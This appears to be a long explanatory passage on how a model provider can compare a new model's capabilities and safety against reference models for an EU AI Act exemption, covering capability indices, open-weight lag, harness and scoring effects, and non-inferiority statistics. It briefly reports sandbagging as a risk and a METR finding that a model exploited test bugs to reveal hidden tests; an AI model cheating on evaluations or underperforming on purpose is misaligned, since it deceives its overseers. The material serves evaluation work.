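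They recommended updating the tests, the threshold and the reference model every six months. They also proposed measures against sandbagging (deliberately underperforming in a test). Companies normally want high scores, but a company that hopes to leave the class benefits from a low one. The method also depends on the choice of tests. For example, they noted that coding benchmarks would be no use for assessing biological abilities. The proposal does not represent the Commission's position.

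*Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, asked for a capability-based alternative to the compute threshold but acknowledged that benchmarks saturate and change too quickly to provide legal certainty on their own.

### Building the comparison

N's provider can carry out a market analysis in four steps:

1. List the models on offer, including ones that people in the EU can download but that no company sells there.
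2. Record the same facts about each model, with the date and the exact version.
3. Rank the models separately for each systemic risk.
4. Work out what each fact implies for the probability or severity of harm from N.

The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, which gives the provider a starting point. The list leaves out weaker models, but one of these can be the strongest model available for public download. Public surveys may also omit models that a company uses only internally or offers to a few selected customers.

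| What to record | How it can change the risk | Weakness of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities for each risk | Greater skill can make an attack more severe or put it within reach of more people | Developers test under different conditions |
| Form of release | Users can remove the safeguards of an open-weight model | Nobody can count the copies in use |
| Price and speed | Cheaper use allows more attempts | List prices leave out discounts and hardware costs |
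| Tools and access | A model with tools can carry out steps that it could otherwise only explain | Customers add tools of their own |
| Safeguards | Effective filters make misuse less likely | Developers keep the details secret |
| Number of users | More users mean more chances of misuse, and a fault reaches more people | Companies count users in different ways, or not at all in public |

The same fact can matter a lot for one risk and little for another. Suppose C costs €10 per million tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) and N costs €2. An influence campaign that sends 100,000 messages of 500 tokens each would cost €500 with C and €100 with N. Both are so cheap that the difference would hardly affect anyone's decision. But if an automated attack on a computer network uses 100 million tokens, trying it on 1,000 networks would cost €1 million with C and €200,000 with N. In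 this example, the lower price makes large-scale hacking more likely but has little effect on manipulation.

A ranking also leaves out the distance between models. N could rank third for hacking skills and nearly match the leader, or it could rank third and be far behind the top two. The provider therefore needs the scores as well as the order, and needs to know how reliable the scores are.

### One scale for many models

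Developers often report results on different benchmarks, so their models are hard to rank directly. A composite index combines the available scores into one number per model. A well-documented example is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI. According to Epoch AI, the index draws on 41 benchmarks and its code is public.

The index uses a method similar to item response theory, which exam designers use to compare candidates who answered different questions. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that a model counts as more capable if it does well on difficult benchmarks, and a benchmark counts as more difficult if capable models do badly on it. Because capability and difficulty depend on each other, the software estimates them together. The index can then compare models that have never taken the same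 test, because other models' scores link the tests.

For each benchmark, the expected score follows an S-shaped curve:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is the steepness of the curve. On an invented benchmark with D = 150 and a = 0.2, a model with a capability of 150 should score 50 percent, one with 158 about 83 percent, one with 170 about 98 percent, and one with 180 about 99.8 percent. Between 170 and 180, ten points of capability add less than two percentage points to the score, so a small error in the score causes a large error in the estimated capability.

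*A benchmark is a sensor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calculates how precisely a model's score on the private problems in FrontierMath Tier 4, which test very advanced mathematics, indicates its ECI. A score of 50 percent implies an ECI of 161.6, give or take 0.75, while a score of 95 percent implies 176, give or take 4. The calculation rests on very simplified assumptions, so the growth in uncertainty matters more than the exact figures.

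Once models score near the top of a benchmark, it no longer shows which of them is more capable. RedMonk (2026), an analyst firm, gives the example of GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems that open and closed models had effectively solved within 16 months of GPT-3.5's result in December 2022. By late 2024, DeepSeek's model matched Claude Sonnet's score of roughly 96 percent, but this is very little evidence of whether the two were equally capable at harder work.

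Epoch AI set the ECI scale arbitrarily, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only the differences between models have meaning. OpenAI's smaller o3-mini, at its high reasoning setting, scored about 140 in the table Epoch AI published with its October 2025 estimate. In May 2026, GPT-5.5 was about 8 points above GPT-5. When the index came out, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon, the length of task a model can complete about half the time. If that relation still held, an 8-point gap would mean a time horizon about three times as long.

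Epoch AI refits the whole index as new results arrive, so a model's value can change even if nobody has retested it. A model needs at least four benchmark results to get a value. Developers may report only their best results, so Epoch AI also uses its own tests and independent leaderboards to offset this. Coverage of smaller models is patchier, according to a comment in the LessWrong version of Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, so W may have a less reliable value than C, or none.

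N won't have an index value before release unless its provider calculates one. The provider could use the public code, but the result might not be comparable with the published values. According to *Epoch AI*, a set of online notes about the organisation, Anthropic runs its own version of the index with hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Too few results link the internal and public tests for Anthropic's values to be directly comparable with Epoch AI's.

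### What a single number hides

A general index poorly represents a model with uneven skills. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low value despite being very capable in its field. It therefore publishes separate values for mathematics, software engineering and cyber. For example, a model with a general value of 155 can have a mathematics value of 160. The cyber index also uses benchmarks that the general index leaves out.

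The problem is clearest when humans and models are on the same scale. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, another LessWrong post, notes that most people get nearly everything right on abstract visual puzzles and do little better than chance on hard science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern. No single number can reflect both patterns, so the post describes an index that scores four skills separately, with an uncertainty estimate for each.

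For the same reason, a lower general index is not enough to pass the test in Appendix 2, since N could score well below P overall and still have more knowledge about viruses.

Even a detailed profile of a model's abilities leaves out much of the risk. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), another study for the Commission's research service, warns that a model below the frontier on general tests can still be dangerous because of its propensities, its deployment or the scale of its use. Vanschoren proposes combining capability tests with benchmarks that test directly for harmful behaviour, and using the more expensive ones only above a capability threshold or in high-risk fields. These safety benchmarks are still at an early stage, particularly for manipulation.

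### How far open-weight models lag

The gap between open-weight and closed models is one of the most useful results of a market analysis because it helps N's provider judge how soon people could have an ability like N's without anyone controlling their access. Researchers usually express this gap in months, by finding when a closed model first reached an open-weight model's current score.

| Source and date | Measure | Estimated lag |
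|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General index (ECI) | 3 months, about 7 points |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index, models since January 2026 | 4 months, 8 points |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Judging furniture assembly from photos | About 7 months |
| UK AI Security Institute, July 2026 | Cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |

For Epoch AI's May estimate, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson averaged the lag of the most capable open-weight models since January. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the change since October as a slight widening. The widening might partly be chance, since each average depends on a few leading models.

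Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that open-weight models are closing the gap with closed models in cyber capabilities. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, AISI used individual cyber tasks and simulated computer networks, and the open-weight models were much cheaper to run.

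The two results can both be correct, because Epoch AI measured general ability and AISI measured hacking, over different periods. N's provider should not apply AISI's range to biological weapons or manipulation, which the cyber tests didn't cover. The gap narrowed once, but that doesn't show it will keep shrinking. The lag also depends on the skill tested. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the lag on a furniture test was almost twice the lag on the general index. The test measures visual and spatial reasoning with 60 photos of three furniture builds.

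*How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong analysis, found that open models' lag was almost twice as large on private benchmarks, whose questions developers can't train on, as on public ones. This fits Epoch AI's warning that developers of open-weight models seem to optimise more aggressively for benchmarks. If the same ratio applied to the general index, the real lag could be closer to eight months than four.

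Some errors make open-weight models look worse than they are. People who run private tests often use outside hosting companies that promise not to keep the questions, and a hosted copy may perform worse than the original. AISI also did no special tuning for the open-weight models, so its results probably understate their performance slightly. Differences in test software can also shift scores, and Epoch AI lists like-for-like scoring as something it still wants to improve.

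The size of the lag also depends on how it is measured. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used the June 2026 index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis and found that GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier. It was still 9 points behind the best closed model at the time, Claude Fable 5, which scored 60. A provider needs the lag in months to estimate when others will have N's abilities, and the distance in points to judge how exceptional N is today.

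AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a lag of four to eight months, based on external data, which covers most of these estimates. N's provider could plan for the two ends of this range as separate scenarios. Four months is the cautious assumption for estimating how soon attackers could do without N, while eight months is the cautious one for estimating how long N's safeguards will matter.

### Government tests of Chinese models

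Some of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, and government institutes have begun to test them. AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) jointly evaluated Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that they used ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University benchmark that measures how far a model gets in turning known vulnerabilities into working attacks. It contains 41 vulnerabilities found after 2023 in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript.

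The leading US models averaged 76.2 percent. Kimi K3 scored far lower and could not complete the hardest stages, but it did better than GLM-5.2 and set a new high for open-weight models. Its safeguards did not block requests to develop exploits or carry out offensive operations. N's provider would therefore rank Kimi K3 below the US models on skill, but it may be easier for an attacker to use.

The Decoder suggests that distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, may explain the weakness in cyber. A model trained mostly on answers to ordinary requests could come close to the original on general benchmarks without learning as much about hacking, so a general index would overestimate its cyber abilities. This explanation is a guess, but the test results don't depend on it.

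A test by two governments has advantages over a developer's own report, because the institutes don't sell the models and they ran the same benchmark on all of them. But a US agency has an interest in how US companies compare with Chinese ones, so it helps that a British institute took part and that a university designed the benchmark. The result also covers only one skill, so N's provider can't use it to judge how Kimi K3 compares on manipulation or on help with biological weapons.

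GLM-5.2 shows a similar gap between capability and safeguards. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the model was only a few months behind leading US models on capability but far behind on safety. Its developer also can't enforce safeguards on copies that people have downloaded. If N's provider ranked models by capability alone, it would miss that GLM-5.2 poses a different kind of risk from a slightly less capable US model.

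### Market data from vendors

Companies that sell AI services or research publish much of the data a market analysis needs. The prices, licence terms and lists of tools they publish are usually reliable enough, because the provider can check them by buying access or downloading the model. Artificial Analysis runs the same benchmarks on many models, which makes its scores easier to compare than those in developers' own announcements.

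Information about users and revenue is harder to verify. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells subscriptions, claims that its estimates of Anthropic's revenue were more accurate than others' estimates. In the firm's *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agentic tasks that brought Anthropic more than $65 billion in annual recurring revenue. They also write that nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work, which would be very hard to establish because anyone can run the model privately. Revenue is also a poor measure of risk, since a few large customers can pay more than millions of occasional users, and people who download a free model may pay nothing.

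Trend lines need the most care. *Prediction* (2026), a post from the AI infrastructure company Doubleword, fitted a straight line to the lag of open-weight models behind closed ones on one index and found that it would reach zero around 3 December 2026. The post treats this result half as a joke, warns that a single benchmark doesn't give the full picture, and repeats the calculation on 18 benchmarks. A more basic problem is that the same line would put open-weight models ahead of closed ones in January, and nothing in the data explains why that should happen. Epoch AI's estimate of the lag rose from three months to four between October 2025 and May 2026.

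## Comparing published test scores

Most figures in a market analysis come from tests that someone else ran. N's provider may also need such figures to show that N scores no higher than its reference model. But a test score describes a model under particular conditions, and a gap between two scores reflects a difference between the models only if these conditions match:

- the task set and its version, meaning the same tasks from the same release of the benchmark;
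- the harness, which is the software around the model that supplies its tools and memory;
- the elicitation effort, such as the prompts, the reasoning level and the number of attempts that testers used to draw out the model's full ability;
- the computing budget, meaning any limit on steps, time or tokens;
- the scoring rule, which determines what counts as success and how much credit partial success earns;
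- the safeguards, which testers may have left on or switched off;
- the version of the model.

N's provider can match nearly all of these for P and W, but for C it depends largely on what C's maker has published.

The direction of a mismatch also matters. N earns an exemption by scoring low, so anything that lowers N's score or raises the reference model's makes the exemption easier to get. Developers publishing their own results want high scores instead. *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch post for OpenAI's flagship model, reports each score as the highest at any level of reasoning effort. If N's provider compared one ordinary run of N with a rival's best result, N would look weaker relative to the rival than it is.

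### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, published *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* on 3 September 2026, the day Astra launched. It reports a score of 62.7 percent with one harness and 99.9 percent with another.

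The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model chooses which notes to carry forward through the game. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its models. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses the conversation when it grows long.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
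|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The table also shows why elicitation effort has to match when comparing scores. In the Standard harness, Astra scored more than three times as high at maximum effort as at low effort. In the other harness, effort made almost no difference. Adding a fixed correction to one column would therefore not have predicted the other.

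About five weeks earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had explained why the company's previous flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so badly on these games. It reported that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each move and, once the record of the game exceeded 175,000 characters, also dropped the oldest messages. With both settings changed, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. OpenAI has an interest in the higher score, but ARC Prize's runs of Astra confirm that the effect is large.

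Press reports then compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, which came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the outlet had made this comparison too, and gives 62.7 against 7.8 as the fair one. That is still a large improvement, but a provider that made the same mistake with N and a reference model could badly misjudge the size of the gap, or even which model scored higher.

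ARC Prize now publishes both results because the Standard harness compares models under identical conditions, while the Provider Adapter tests what a model can do with the features its maker built for it, which is closer to what customers get. The Provider Adapter result usually matters more for judging risk, since an attacker will use whichever software works best. That software may come from someone other than the model's maker. According to TNW, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 percent on ARC-AGI-3 but cleared every level with a harness that Nvidia built.

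Appendix 3.2 of the Code, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, similarly requires the provider to test N with the software and tools its users are likely to have, judging partly by how customers already use similar models. The provider must also match the elicitation abilities of the people who might misuse N in the scenario it is assessing.

Suppose P and N each solve 40 percent of a set of hacking tasks in a plain harness. N's provider then learns that C's customers run C in a harness with long-term memory and could do the same with N. In that harness, P solves 50 percent of the tasks and N solves 70 percent. N therefore fails the comparison under the conditions that Appendix 3.2 requires, despite the equal scores in the plain harness. The provider also can't keep P's old score and test only N in the new harness, because it would not know how much of N's gain came from the harness.

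### Budgets and repeated attempts

OpenAI tested Sol on 20 serious vulnerabilities from June to August 2026 in V8, a Chrome component that also features in ExploitBench. The launch post gives Sol a score of 5.5 percent. In a footnote, OpenAI calls this figure an artefact of the benchmark's 300-turn limit and says the model reached 11.5 percent when it ran into fewer limits. The company gave the press a different reason. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the post briefly showed the higher figure, and that OpenAI considered reverting it because it reflected a reasoning level that customers could not buy. Under either explanation, the score roughly doubled without any change to the model.

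The same budget can also affect two models differently. The research group XLANG Lab released OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of 108 long office and computer tasks, and ran it with limits of 150, 300 and 500 steps. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 levelled off near 13 percent of tasks completed, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 reached 20.6 percent but used more than five times as many tokens. A tight token budget would probably have narrowed or reversed that gap. If N is cheap to run, as its provider intends, a fixed token budget taken from an older, more expensive model could be a poor guide to how many tokens a determined user would use.

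Scores also depend on the number of attempts allowed. *SoftwareGym* (2026) reports that Seed 2.1 Pro scored 72.6, 70.1 and 68.5 percent on three runs of the same 244 desktop tasks, and 79.5 percent when a task counted as solved if any of the three runs succeeded. The gap is widest where a single attempt often fails. On a reverse-engineering benchmark in OpenAI's launch post, Sol solved 55.9 percent of tasks at the first attempt and 68.7 percent within four. Someone trying to break into a network can usually try again, so a success rate over several attempts may be more relevant to cyber offence, as long as both models get the same number of attempts.

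### Task sets and scoring rules

OSWorld 2.0 also has two scoring rules. Testers check the final state of the computer against a list of checkpoints, about 27 for each task on average. Under all-or-nothing scoring, a task counts only if the model earns full credit. Under partial scoring, the model gets a share of the credit. If s is a model's score on one task, from 0 to 1, and there are N tasks, *RSIAgent* (2026) writes the two totals as:

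all-or-nothing score = 100 × (number of tasks with s = 1) / N

partial score = 100 × (sum of all s) / N

Opus 4.8 scored 20.6 percent under the all-or-nothing rule and 54.8 percent under partial scoring in the same test. The choice of rule can change which model scores higher. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) reports 21.2 percent for its largest model under the all-or-nothing rule, slightly above Opus 4.8, and 53.3 percent under partial scoring, slightly below. Different teams ran these tests, and the differences are too small to support ranking either model above the other.

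A reader who missed the scoring rule would make a much bigger mistake with Astra, whose 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0 in OpenAI's table is more than three times Opus 4.8's 20.6 percent. Astra's figure uses partial scoring and a later release of the benchmark, and it covers only the tasks that work without internet access (82 of 108, according to *RSIAgent*). The same row of OpenAI's table has a fairer comparison, with Sol at 65.7 percent and Claude Opus 5 at 70.2 percent. Even there, according to a footnote, the Claude score follows the official settings, while Anthropic used modified tasks and grading in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1.

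The right scoring rule for a risk assessment depends on the scenario. If N might help a human hacker, partial scoring is appropriate because three quarters of an attack is useful to someone who can finish it. If the scenario is a model attacking a network without help, a nearly complete attack may do little damage, so all-or-nothing scoring is more accurate.

Evaluators must also decide how to score attempts in which a model cheats. When METR (2026) measured Sol's time horizon, the model often exploited bugs in the test environment or used methods that the task ruled out. For example, it packed code into an interim submission that revealed the hidden tests. METR's standard rule counts such attempts as failures, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours.

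These estimates are also very uncertain. The 95 percent interval runs from 5 to 40 hours for the lowest estimate and from 13 to 11,400 hours for the middle one, because leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data on several long tasks. METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement of the model's abilities. It relied partly on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that Sol was not far beyond the state of the art.

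Suppose N and P have equal skill, but N cheats more often. Under METR's standard rule, N gets the lower score, so it looks safer on the scores alone. But its tendency to break rules could make it more dangerous. N's provider should therefore report the cheating rate next to the score and consider that rate when checking for known differences in propensities.

The code that extracts a model's final answers can change its test score. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) reports that a change to this code raised one model's accuracy on school maths problems from 23.2 to 56.6 percent, even though the model's output was identical.

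### Safeguards and model versions

A model's test scores understate its capabilities if its safeguards make it refuse questions. OpenAI dealt with this in several ways in one launch post. On two benchmarks, the scores it lists for Anthropic's Claude Fable come from Mythos, which is Fable with fewer safeguards. It left Fable out of three science benchmarks because the model refused most of the questions. On a healthcare test, OpenAI used Claude Opus 5 as a fallback when Fable 5.1 refused, so the published score for Fable 5.1 partly reflects Opus 5's answers.

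OpenAI switched off Astra's production safeguards before running two hacking benchmarks, and Astra scored 100 percent on one of them, ExploitBench. The version on general sale refuses advanced cyber tasks, such as writing exploits to prove that a vulnerability is real. A rival that tested only that version would get a far lower score, which would reflect OpenAI's safeguards rather than Astra's ability.

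N's provider has the same problem with C. It can remove its own filters from N, but it can query C only with C's filters in place. An unfiltered N would then look more capable than C, so the provider would fail the comparison and lose only an exemption. The opposite error is worse. If C's maker publishes scores for an unfiltered C, and N's provider compares them with scores for a filtered N, N can pass even though it is more capable.

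It can also be hard for outsiders to tell which version of a model a score describes. OpenAI says that the version of Sol in one part of ChatGPT differs slightly from the one in its table. Forlini compared archived copies of the Astra launch post and found that Fable 5.1's score on FrontierMath Tier 4 fell from 87.8 to 78 percent within hours, then stood at 83 percent the next day. The score later returned to 87.8 percent. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact version, harness and run. The initial drop of nearly ten points was larger than that.

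N's provider should save a dated copy of any published score that it relies on, including the footnotes. Vincent Sunn Chen of the AI company Snorkel AI suggested to Forlini that companies should report what has changed about a test whenever they revise a score. Vanschoren recommends that regulators help define standard procedures, because results can otherwise become incomparable across models and providers.

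### Safety scores depend on the wording too

The comparison must cover more than capability benchmarks, because Appendix 2 also rules out known differences in propensities and safeguards that could raise the risk. Evidence for this comes from tests of how models respond to harmful requests. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of such tests on 18 models as the Systemic Risk Index. The tests use 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks, sorted under the Code's four specified risks. A higher score means a safer model.

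The researchers first gave each model the original prompt. They used these results only as a baseline, because a developer may have trained its model on public benchmarks. They then reworded each request in several ways without changing its intent, and put it into a realistic scenario with background documents and some pressure to complete the task. The index can show a model's average over these conditions or its worst case, which counts only the lowest score on each item.

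| Model | Original prompts | Scenarios | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 80 | 88 | 84 | 65 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 79 | 66 | 72 | 50 |
| Qwen 3.7 Flash | 81 | 64 | 72 | 49 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 74 | 72 | 72 | 36 |

Every model scored lower in the worst case than on average, by between 14 and 37 points. Some drop was inevitable, because the lowest of several results can't be higher than their average, and chance variation alone widens the gap. But the size of the drop varied a lot. Gemma, Qwen and Llama were practically tied on average, but Llama was 13 or 14 points behind the others in the worst case. Sol and Gemma looked equally safe on the original prompts but were 22 points apart in the scenarios.

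Equal results on a public set of harmful prompts would therefore be weak evidence that N's refusals are as reliable as P's. The worst case is the better measure for misuse, since a malicious user whose first request fails can rephrase it.

The index also lets users decide how much a model's general capability should count against it. If s is the safety score, c is the capability score from an outside index and w is a weight between 0 and 1, the combined score is:

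score = s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w

For example, a capable model with s = 80 and c = 60 ranks above a weaker one with s = 60 and c = 20 if w is 0, but at w = 0.5 the capable model scores about 57 and the weaker one about 69. Neither order is wrong, since the first ranks the models by how well they behave and the second also accounts for how much harm each could do if its safeguards failed.

Emmerson and colleagues do not present the index as a measure of legal compliance, and it has relevant limits. A human rater judged that 83 percent of sampled rewritten prompts preserved the original harm, but only two thirds of those about manipulation did. A model's score can also change when its provider alters the filters on its servers. In a survey of 21 users, nearly all understood what the score represents, but only 10 agreed that they understood what it does not represent.

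### "No higher than the reference" as a statistical test

Chance affects test scores even when all the conditions match. The Code gives no method for dealing with this, but the non-inferiority test is suitable. Medical researchers use it to show that a new treatment is not worse than the old one by more than a set margin. N's provider likewise needs to show that N is not more capable than the reference model by more than a set margin.

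The provider first chooses the margin m. It then assumes the opposite of what it hopes to show, namely that N's true success rate exceeds the reference's by at least m. It can reject this assumption if:

d + 1.645 × SE < m

Here d is N's observed score minus the reference's, and SE is the standard error of that difference, which measures how much it would vary by chance. The left side is the upper limit of a one-sided 95 percent confidence interval. If the two models took different tasks, or if the provider knows only their totals, the standard error for n tasks per model is:

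SE = √[ (p_N(1 − p_N) + p_R(1 − p_R)) / n ]

p_N and p_R are the two observed success rates. Suppose N solves 46 of 100 tasks and W solves 44. W may not qualify as a safe reference model, but it makes a good example, because N's provider can run it on any tasks it likes. The difference is 2 points and the standard error is about 7 points, so the upper limit is 2 + 1.645 × 7.03, or about 13.6 points. The result is compatible with N being 13 points better than W, and N would fail the test with any margin smaller than that.

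An ordinary significance test would find no significant difference between 46 and 44 percent. This would not show that the models are equal, because a small test rarely finds any difference. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model performs as well as the original and found that none came with an advance statement of how large a difference would still count as equal.

The provider can work out beforehand how many tasks it needs. If the two models are truly equal and the provider wants an 80 percent chance of passing, the number is:

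n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × V / m²

V is the variance for a single task. When the two models are tested on separate sets of tasks, V is 2p(1 − p), where p is the true success rate of both models. With p = 45 percent and a margin of 5 points, this gives about 1,225 tasks per model.

The provider needs far fewer tasks if both models take the same ones and it compares their results task by task, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends. Only tasks that exactly one model solves then add to the uncertainty, so V becomes the share of such tasks. If that share is 20 percent, about 495 shared tasks are enough.

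The assumed 20 percent disagreement rate may be too low. Singh found a median disagreement of 12 percent in a large collection of comparisons, but most were between a model and its own compressed version. N and W have different makers, so they may disagree more often. At 40 percent disagreement, the provider would need about 990 tasks. If the two models' successes were unrelated, pairing would not reduce the number of tasks needed.

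Pairing is often impossible for a closed rival such as C, because the provider would need C's result on each task and system cards usually give only totals. None of the 16 claims in Singh's audit came with item-level results on the relevant tasks. The provider could pay to run its own tasks on C, but C's filters would apply again.

The required number also depends on the true difference between the models:

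| True difference between N and W | Shared tasks needed for a 5-point margin |
|---|---|
| N is 2 points better | about 1,370 |
| The models are equal | about 495 |
| N is 3 points worse | about 190 |

This assumes that the models disagree on 20 percent of tasks. A new model that is clearly weaker than its reference can pass with a short test, but one that is slightly better needs a very long test, even though the difference is within the margin.

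A margin of 5 points is arguably too wide to count as the "negligible" error that the Code allows. A 1-point margin would take more than 12,000 shared tasks, because halving the margin quadruples the number of tasks needed. Many relevant benchmarks are far smaller. If N and its reference each tried ExploitBench's 41 vulnerabilities once, disagreed on 20 percent and got the same total, the upper limit on the difference between their scores would still be about 11.5 points. Tasks that resemble each other provide less information than the same number of independent tasks, and *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) derives versions of the test for such clustered data.

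*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that randomness in a model's answers typically causes more uncertainty than the choice of tasks. Running each task several times and averaging the results reduces the uncertainty from randomness, but it can't make 41 vulnerabilities representative of all those an attacker might find.

The provider should also fix the margin before it sees the results. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) tested whether compressed programming models were within 3 points of less compressed versions on 542 tasks, and reports that the margin was chosen after the data came in. Two of the three model sizes with reported results narrowly missed the usual threshold, with adjusted p-values of 0.051. With a slightly wider margin, both would have passed, so a company with an exemption at stake would be tempted to choose the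 margin after seeing the results.

Rare behaviour is even harder to compare. Suppose N gives a harmful answer to 1 percent of dangerous requests and P to 0.5 percent. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that a test needs about 3,679 prompts per model to have an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference. A test using HarmBench, a widely used set of 400 harmful prompts, would detect it less than a fifth of the time. Showing that N's own rate is below some limit takes fewer prompts. If N gave no harmful answers to 400 prompts, its true rate would probably be below 0.75 percent. For harmful answers, a limit on N's own rate may therefore be more useful than a claim that N is no worse than P.

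### Why N must pass on every benchmark

The score condition in Appendix 2 applies to each relevant benchmark separately, since N could score below P on average and still know more about viruses. Because N must pass the statistical test on every benchmark, the provider does not need to correct for the number of comparisons. That correction is needed when people search a long table for any significant difference, since some will appear by chance. After such a correction, *evalci* (2026) found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring models in one public comparison were no longer significant. The provider's claim, however, fails if N fails a single test. If N truly exceeds its reference by the full margin on one benchmark, it has at most a 5 percent chance of passing the test for that benchmark, however many other benchmarks there are.

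Requiring N to pass on every benchmark makes the provider's task harder. If N is truly equal to P on six benchmarks, and each test has an 80 percent chance of showing it, N passes all six only about 26 percent of the time if the results are independent. To restore an 80 percent chance overall, the provider needs about 945 shared tasks per benchmark instead of 495. This gives providers an incentive to use fewer benchmarks or to describe the difficult ones as irrelevant. A provider that lists its benchmarks before testing, with a reason for each, can more easily defend its choice to the AI Office.

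### Equal scores at the ceiling

The non-inferiority test can also pass a model too easily. OpenAI's table and ARC Prize's Standard harness give these scores for Astra and Sol:

| Benchmark | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 96.0% | 94.6% |
| ARC-AGI-1 (visual puzzles) | 98.5% | 97.5% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (work on a command line) | 57.9% | 37.3% |
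| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 | 64.6% | 22.4% |
| ARC-AGI-3 (Standard harness) | 62.7% | 7.8% |

The models score almost the same in the first two rows, but the other rows show larger differences between them. The older benchmarks no longer distinguish strong models from one another, and the few questions that remain unsolved may be ambiguous or have incorrect reference answers.

Scores near the ceiling also make the test easier to pass. If the reference scores 96 percent, N can't beat it by more than 4 points, so its true lead can't exceed a 5-point margin, no matter how capable it is. The test needs fewer tasks too, because the models succeed on almost all of them and chance has less effect. For two models that both score 97 percent, about 145 separate tasks per model are enough, compared with 1,225 at 45 percent. A provider's most convincing statistics could therefore come from benchmarks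 that can't show whether N is much more capable than the reference.

The highest achievable score on a benchmark can be below 100 percent. OpenAI notes that some of the 20 recent vulnerabilities in its V8 test may be impossible to exploit under the test's conditions, so a perfect score may be out of reach. A benchmark with many broken tasks could be saturated at 70 percent, and someone who saw only the scores would assume models could still improve a lot.

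The Code offers some protection, because it requires the benchmarks to be "at least state-of-the-art", and a test that most leading models have nearly solved hardly fits that description. Vanschoren expects static safety benchmarks to become obsolete as models advance and suggests that regulators update them every six months, as others have proposed for capability benchmarks. The simplest precaution for N's provider is to choose tasks on which P scores near the middle of the range. When the provider replaces a benchmark with a harder one, it has to run P on the new tasks too, because P's score on the old ones can't replace a score on the new ones.

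## Which findings carry over from one model to another

Between models of equal general ability, findings about skills carry over fairly well, findings about behaviour much less, and findings about resistance to misuse hardly at all. Suppose N and C score the same on general benchmarks under matched test conditions. N's provider can then infer a fair amount about N's hacking ability from C's public results on hacking tests. C's cheating rate in an outside audit is much weaker evidence of how often N will cheat, and the time testers needed to get past C's filters is almost no evidence of how well N's will hold.

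### Capabilities

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Epoch AI measured this with rank correlations, which compare the order of models on two tests (1 means the same order, 0 means no relation). The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different ones. If scores roughly follow a bell curve, the chance that the model ahead on one test is also ahead on the other is:

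chance of the same order = 1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

The chance that the model that wins one task also wins another is about 79 percent when the correlation r is 0.79 and 74 percent when r is 0.68. So if model N beats model C at programming, there is still roughly one chance in four that C beats N on a given task in another category.

These figures are probably too optimistic for N and C. Epoch AI warns that benchmark scores correlate more strongly when the models compared span many years, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. N and C are rivals from the same period, so a general score distinguishes them less well.

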